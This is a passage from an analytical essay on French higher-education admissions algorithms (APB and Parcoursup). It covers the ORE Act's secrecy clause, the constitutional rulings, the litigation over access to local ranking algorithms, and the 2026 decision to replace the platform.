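The government replied that the committee had no evidence about how teachers deliberated. It argued that a spreadsheet could not judge how well an applicant's plans fitted a course, because this depended partly on motivation, which nobody could quantify, so a human decision was unavoidable. It added that Parcoursup already displayed the criteria and that the ethics committee would guard against abuses. As a concession, it offered Parliament an annual report from the ethics committee on how the admissions had gone.

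The two houses failed to agree on a joint text on 6 April. The Assemblée nationale restored the secrecy clause on 12 April, and the Sénat then deleted it again. On 14 May the Assemblée nationale, which has the last word, rejected *Amendement n° 2* (Peu, 2018), a final attempt to remove the clause, and passed the bill. *Le Monde* reported the arguments the next day in *Parcoursup : le « secret des délibérations » sera maintenu*.

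Belloubet told MPs that, without the clause, 13,000 committees would have all their discussions published just because they might have used an algorithm. This was an exaggeration, since the 2016 duties cover an algorithm's rules and how it was applied, not what teachers say in a meeting. She had a better argument in the Conseil d'État's 2016 decision, since a committee's choice of weights could count as preparation for its deliberations. But if a committee applies the same weights to thousands of applicants, they look much more like a rule than an opinion about anyone in particular. Jean-François Balaudé, the president of Nanterre university, said he favoured publishing his own university's algorithm and that other presidents felt the same.

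Belloubet also said that without this protection, committees would either follow the spreadsheet mechanically or stop using it and process every file by hand. This does not seem to follow, because a committee can publish its weights and still depart from them when it reads a file.

Joissains thought it was an illusion that teachers would read every application, and predicted that they would examine only a minority seriously. She said that the real secret was the lack of any proper human sorting. She had no figures for Parcoursup, which had not yet made its first offers, but her prediction was reasonable. Under APB, staff on one selective course had cut 8,000 applications to 2,000 before reading any.

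She also cited a CNIL opinion of 22 March 2018. In her account, the CNIL had pointed out that the secrecy clause would have no real effect, because the 1978 Act and the GDPR contained similar transparency rules that the ORE Act did not set aside. The CNIL presumably had in mind, in part, article 39 of the 1978 Act, which the ministry had breached with APB. Joissains expected students to raise the point with the CNIL.

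### The ruling of 12 June 2018

The parliamentarians who challenged the new data protection law before the Conseil constitutionnel argued that public bodies would abandon their duty to consider each case if they let an algorithm decide. They also argued that, because some algorithms rewrite their own rules, officials would not know which rules they had applied and would in effect have handed over the government's power to make regulations.

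The Conseil rejected these arguments in decision no. 2018-765 DC. It held that the new article 10 only lets a public body use an algorithm to assess a person's situation, under rules and criteria the body has defined in advance. The article does not allow the body to make decisions without a legal basis or to apply rules other than those of the law in force. The Conseil then relied on the Act's safeguards and drew two firm limits from them.

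A public body cannot use an algorithm as the sole basis for a decision if disclosing how it works would breach a secret protected under the 2016 rules. It also cannot rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without officials' control and approval, because officials must be able to explain in detail how they treated a person. Public bodies can still use machine learning in other ways. They could presumably train a model, check it and freeze its rules before using it, provided that they could still explain the results. They could also use a self-revising system to advise an official who really made the decision.

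The Conseil did not rule on the secrecy clause in this decision or in its March decision on the ORE Act. Still, the limit on secret algorithms largely answers Joissains's worry. By the same logic, a university that keeps its formula secret needs people to make the decisions. But an applicant who cannot see the formula will struggle to show that no person made the decision.

### Would APB have been lawful under the new text?

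APB would probably have been lawful under the 2018 rules, but only if the ministry had run it very differently. The amended Article 10 would no longer have prohibited ranking applicants solely by algorithm.

Some of the conditions would have been easy to meet. APB ranked applicants by district, choices and family situation, none of which is on the list of sensitive data. It followed fixed rules, so the limit on self-revising algorithms would not have affected it. The ministry would have had to add a sentence to each decision saying that an algorithm had made it. It would also have had to replace its standard reply with a proper explanation, which is fairly simple for a program that sorts people by one criterion after another. Someone would have had to write a full description of the system, because the Cour des comptes could not find one.

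Appeals would have cost more, because the ministry would have needed staff to re-examine contested cases.

The hardest condition to meet is that the algorithm may apply only the law in force. The minister would have had to issue a valid regulation that defined "home", set the order of the criteria and provided for the lottery. The Conseil d'État also allowed a lottery only among a small number of tied applicants, and it is not clear that the 40,000 or so who faced a draw in 2015, or even the 3,187 who lost, were few enough.

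With such a regulation, APB might even have passed the stricter test that the Sénat wanted, because an official can establish which district someone lives in, or where they ranked a course on their list, without using judgement. A program that ranked Parcoursup applicants by how well they fitted a course would have failed that test. The June Act does not clearly forbid such a program. The main obstacles are the ORE Act and the government's view that only people can apply that Act's criteria.

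## Disputes over Parcoursup, from 2018 to the decision to replace it

Soon after Parcoursup sent out its first offers in May 2018, two questions from the CNIL's notice came up again. One was whether a person was really making the decision, and the other was whether rejected applicants could find out the reasons for it. The ministry had the answers under APB, but under Parcoursup thousands of application review committees had them, and the secrecy clause in the ORE Act let those committees keep their local algorithms largely secret.

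### Early objections to the secrecy clause

Two public bodies criticised the clause in January 2019. The student union Unef had asked the Université des Antilles for its algorithm, and the Commission d'accès aux documents administratifs had to give an opinion on the request. On 10 January the commission wrote that it regretted the law but had to accept it, because Parliament had reserved access for applicants who asked, which excluded third parties such as a union. It interpreted the applicants' right broadly, saying they had to be able to learn the criteria, methods and reasons completely and effectively, which could include details of the algorithm. The commission also encouraged universities to publish their algorithms voluntarily. The Conseil constitutionnel quoted this opinion at length in its commentary on the case that Unef later brought.

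The other critic was Jacques Toubon, the Defender of Rights, whose independent authority deals with discrimination and complaints about public services. Local opposition politicians and a group of associations and unions had complained to him about Parcoursup. On 21 January, he made public his decision 2019-021, with five recommendations to the higher education minister (AEF Info, 2019, *Le secret des délibérations du jury ne doit pas s'opposer à l'information*).

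Toubon's main objection was that applicants had to choose their courses without knowing how much weight a committee would give to each criterion. They could find out only individually and after a refusal, when it was too late to choose differently. He argued that publishing the weights would not breach the secrecy of deliberations, because it would reveal the rule a committee applied to everyone, not its opinion of any one applicant. He wanted the minister to change the law so that applicants had this information before they chose. His other recommendations included more consistent quotas for scholarship holders and a study of where pupils with vocational and technological *baccalauréats* ended up.

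A decree of 26 March 2019 required every course to display on the platform the "general criteria" for examining applications, but the committee still set the detailed method within those criteria.

### Unef's case

Unef, meanwhile, had gone to court, and the administrative court in Guadeloupe ordered the Université des Antilles to give the union its algorithm and source code. The judges reasoned that the secrecy clause restricted what applicants could obtain but did not expressly remove the general right of access to administrative documents, so third parties still had that right. Oddly, this meant a union could obtain a formula that applicants could not.

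The Conseil d'État overturned the judgment on 12 June 2019. It accepted that local algorithms would normally fall under the general right of access, but concluded from the wording of the clause and the parliamentary debates that Parliament had meant to replace that right with a narrower one. Only applicants could ask for information, and only about the criteria and methods used for their own application. Universities remained free to publish more.

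Unef had also asked the universities of La Réunion and Corsica for their algorithms. Both refused in November 2018, and the local courts rejected the union's challenges. This time Unef challenged the clause, using a procedure that lets a party to a court case argue that a law already in force is unconstitutional. The union relied on article 15 of the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man, which gives society the right to hold public officials to account. On 15 January 2020, the Conseil d'État found the argument serious enough to refer to the Conseil constitutionnel.

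### What institutions must publish, and when

The Conseil constitutionnel's *Decision no. 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020* (2020) did not give Unef the algorithms, but in it the Conseil held for the first time that article 15 guarantees a general right of access to administrative documents. Parliament can limit this right in the public interest if the limits are not disproportionate.

The Conseil agreed that protecting the committees' independence was in the public interest. Parliament had taken the view that choosing criteria for an algorithm could not be separated from judging each application. This is the opposite of what Toubon had argued, and the Conseil adopted it without really testing it. It then looked at how much people could still find out:

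- **Before applying**, applicants can see on the platform what knowledge and skills a course expects, and its general criteria. Anyone else can request the same information.
- **After a refusal**, the information that applicants can request under the secrecy clause can include how the institution weighted its criteria, and which criteria an algorithm used.
- **After the national admissions procedure ends**, each institution must publish the criteria by which it examined applications. If it used algorithms, it must also state to what extent. It must respect applicants' privacy, and it may publish the information as a report.

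The last duty was new. The Conseil found it excessive to withhold the criteria from everyone except applicants even after admissions were over, so it upheld the clause only on condition that institutions publish the criteria.

The duty does not cover an institution's source code or spreadsheet, and it applies only after that year's admissions are finished, so the published information can help only later applicants. The Conseil also mentioned weights only when discussing what a rejected applicant can request. A university could therefore argue that it need publish only a list of criteria, without their weights.

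### Does a person really decide?

The Conseil upheld the clause partly on the ground that a decision on an application can never rest on an algorithm alone, because the review committee and then the head of the institution must assess the applicant's merits. It was interpreting the Education Code and made no finding about how committees work in practice.

In guidance for universities on 20 November 2019, the CNIL had also treated Parcoursup decisions as not fully automated. In its view, the GDPR therefore did not require universities to explain their algorithms to applicants. It recommended, but did not require, that they tell applicants after a decision about the logic of any algorithm, its importance and its likely consequences. By contrast, in 2017 it had found the ministry in breach for not explaining APB's logic. The CNIL's reason for making the explanation optional would not apply if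 a spreadsheet in fact decided who got in.

Committees may not have time to assess every applicant. Two MPs, the Socialist Pierrick Courbon and the centrist Frantz Gumbs, examined this question for the Assemblée nationale's education committee. *Mission flash sur Parcoursup* (Courbon and Gumbs, 2026) cites a lycée in Bordeaux that received 2,935 applications for 96 places in its scientific *classes préparatoires* in 2018. At ten minutes per file, one person would have needed 489 hours, or more than three months.

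Some universities have many more applicants. The committee for the law degree at Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne had to rank more than 19,000 applicants for 745 places. If each application took ten minutes, ten teachers would need about nine full working weeks to review them all. In 2025 committees had two months, April and May, and most members presumably also had to teach during that time.

Only 2,063 of the Paris 1 applicants received an offer, so the teachers could sensibly have let a formula produce a first ranking and then read the files of people near the cut-off, instead of spending ten minutes on every file. But the formula alone would then have decided the outcome for most of the other 17,000 or so applicants, and it is hard to see how that satisfies a ruling that requires human assessment of each application.

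### Evidence on the local algorithms

The Cour des comptes examined the committees in a report of February 2020, two months before the ruling. It found that they increasingly used software to pre-rank applicants. The expectations that courses published did not always match the settings their committees finally used. The auditors also doubted the legal basis for the secrecy, because the committees, unlike examination juries, leave the final decision to the head of the institution. They recommended repealing the clause and publishing the pre-ranking algorithms. In July 2019, after an inquiry by Jacques Grosperrin, the Sénat's culture committee had also called for institutions to publish their criteria.

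By the time Courbon and Gumbs reported, on 17 February 2026, applicants could see much more, and APB had offered nothing comparable. In response to the 2020 ruling, the ministry had required every course to write an annual report on how it examined applications. Each course's Parcoursup page also gives a percentage for each broad criterion. A course might give 60% to academic results, 4% to personal qualities and 2% to outside activities. Within each criterion, labels ranging from "complementary" to "essential" show how much each element counts.

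These percentages are useful only if the committee applies them. The MPs heard about a pupil who had asked why a selective course rejected them at the first stage. The reply appeared to show a calculation based entirely on school marks, and it did not mention motivation, which the course's page described as "essential" and weighted at 15%. This was a single case, and the MPs said they feared, but did not know, that other committees with many files also made their first cut on marks alone.

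Some selective courses acknowledge a similar practice in their annual reports, which can list "the algorithmic rank obtained" among the grounds for eliminating an applicant before the committee draws up its final ranking. This looks very close to a refusal by algorithm alone. Courbon and Gumbs wrote only that it raised several questions, and accepted that committees were entitled to use algorithms. They wanted courses to display any such cut-off prominently, explain at which stage each criterion counts, and publish their pre-ranking algorithms. The Cour des comptes had made the last recommendation six years earlier.

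Few applicants challenge the results. The education ombudsman received fewer than 200 complaints about Parcoursup in 2024. This is weak evidence that people are satisfied, because Claire Hédon, then the Defender of Rights, told the MPs that applicants do not know whom to complain to or on what grounds. In a 2025 survey, 53% of lycée pupils considered the procedure transparent but only 34% considered it fair, so better explanations may not be enough to convince people that it is fair.

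The choice of formula also affects fairness. The ministry's spreadsheet treats the same mark from any two schools as equal, even if one marks much more generously. Sciences Po Bordeaux, a selective school, built its own tool, which measures how far pupils' marks are above or below their class average and favours scholarship holders and pupils from schools in an equal-opportunity scheme. According to Vincent Tiberj, the sociologist behind it, the share of scholarship holders rose from 6.5% in 2017 to between 10% and 11.5% from 2019. Other factors may explain part of this increase, since Parcoursup also introduced quotas for scholarship holders and the school's applications tripled. Still, the example is a reason not to treat every local algorithm as a problem, and to publish them so that people can compare which applicants they favour.

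### The protests and the government's reversal

Student organisations had been complaining about a lack of funding since mid-September 2026, according to 24matins' *Universités, Parcoursup, privé, ce que promet désormais Lecornu* (2026). Lycée pupils were protesting by October, and Parcoursup became one of their main targets. At first the government defended the platform. On 19 October it published admissions figures showing that a record 1,046,000 people had applied that year and that 91.5% of lycée pupils had received an offer. *Beaucoup pestent contre Parcoursup dans la rue* (Boero, 2026) reported that the government would improve the platform but not abolish it.

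One week later the government changed its mind. On 26 October the education and higher education ministers announced that they would replace Parcoursup, in a plan set out in the Ministère de l'Education nationale's *Remplacement de la plateforme Parcoursup, plafonnement du nombre d’élèves par classe* (2026). The change has two stages:

1. For the 2027 admissions Parcoursup stays, but every course must make its criteria public and understandable, and applicants will receive an explanation of each refusal.
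2. A new system takes over for 2028.

*Suppression de Parcoursup, et après ?* (Mollier-Sabet, 2026), Public Sénat's report on a debate about the plan, dates the abolition to the 2027 admissions, but the ministry treats that year as a transition. A reform committee of pupils, teachers and ministers was to design the replacement, and the government promised a bill if the changes needed one. It also announced 15,000 more places in higher education and a limit of 28 pupils in *seconde* classes, the first year of lycée.

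The promise to publish criteria adds little unless it covers the criteria that committees actually apply, since every course already displays a list with percentages. Explaining each refusal would be a bigger change, because applicants currently have to ask for an explanation. But oversubscribed non-selective courses use waiting lists instead of refusals. Most of the 19,000 applicants for law at Paris 1 would have stayed on the waiting list until admissions closed. Applicants like them will get no explanation unless the government counts that outcome as a refusal.

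### The case for keeping Parcoursup

Defenders of the platform argue that people blame it for shortages it did not create. Courbon and Gumbs called it a scapegoat for the underfunding of public higher education. On the day of the government's announcement, *Parcoursup*, a statement by Alayrangues (2026) for the French computing society, compared the platform to a thermometer that measures how the state has failed young people. France Universités, the universities' association, similarly called for improving Parcoursup and thoroughly reforming the guidance given to pupils in *améliorer Parcoursup et réformer l'orientation*.

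The blogger Jean-Michel Catin was much ruder about supporters of abolishing Parcoursup, who by then included parties of the radical left, the far right and the mainstream right. In *'Abrogation de Parcoursup'* (2026), he compared abolition to hydroxychloroquine, the discredited Covid treatment. He argued that any replacement would face the same uneven standards among school-leavers and the same regional imbalances. In his view, the real taboo was that academics want to choose their students.

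Parcoursup has a respectable administrative record. In 2025, only 38 of 980,000 applicants were officially still looking for a place in October, although Courbon and Gumbs estimated that at least 10,000 lycée pupils had dropped out of the process without telling the ministry what they were doing instead. The platform also lets pupils everywhere see and apply to the same courses. The president of Paris Sciences et Lettres, a highly selective university, said that applications for its 900 places had risen from 10,000 to 25,000. Previously, 80% of its students had come from the big Paris lycées, but now they came from all over France.

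The MPs nevertheless judged Parcoursup a political failure. Despite the aims of the ORE Act, failure rates had hardly fallen and as many students as before were changing course. The social mix of students had not changed much either.

The case for keeping the platform is quite strong on human intervention and explanations, because the committees make the disputed choices, not the national software. Parliament could open up the local algorithms by repealing the secrecy clause, without replacing Parcoursup. A new platform that relied on the same committees, with the same number of files and the same spreadsheets, would have the same problems.

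### The walkout and the Defender's recommendation

Unions considered the announcement inadequate and continued their protests, as 24matins reported in *Parcoursup promis à la sortie, mais la colère lycéenne demeure* (2026). When the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, convened the reform committee on 9 November, the organisations representing pupils, students and staff walked out.

According to Le Café pédagogique's *Comité Parcoursup* (2026), the youth organisations left the meeting because they refused to sit with far-right parliamentarians and UNI, a right-wing student union. Journal du Net's *Les organisations lycéennes, étudiantes et syndicales quittent la réunion sur Parcoursup* (2026) adds that they objected to the presence of employers' representatives. Venetitay (2026), in *Comité de réforme Parcoursup*, an account for the teachers' union SNES-FSU, also blamed the government's methods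 and unsatisfactory answers. The day after the meeting, Lecornu wrote to university presidents to confirm funding for 5,000 more degree places, on top of the 15,000 already announced.

On 18 November François-Noël Buffet, the Defender of Rights since July, presented a report on children's rights in the digital age. In Recommendation 16, he asks the two education ministries to guarantee effective human intervention in admissions, ensure that institutions actually publish the criteria of their local algorithms, and stop committees from considering an applicant's school. LCP's *Parcoursup* (2026) quotes his explanation that opaque criteria prevent applicants from understanding a refusal and can hide indirect bias.

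People who otherwise agree on transparency disagree about whether to hide the name of an applicant's school. Courbon and Gumbs also wanted to hide it, because it might lead to discrimination. But heads of institutions told them that they used it to help pupils from disadvantaged schools, as the tool at Sciences Po Bordeaux does.

Buffet's first two requests closely resemble what the CNIL asked of the ministry in 2017 and what Toubon recommended in 2019. The government had wanted the reform committee's first recommendations by the end of November, three weeks after the walkout.
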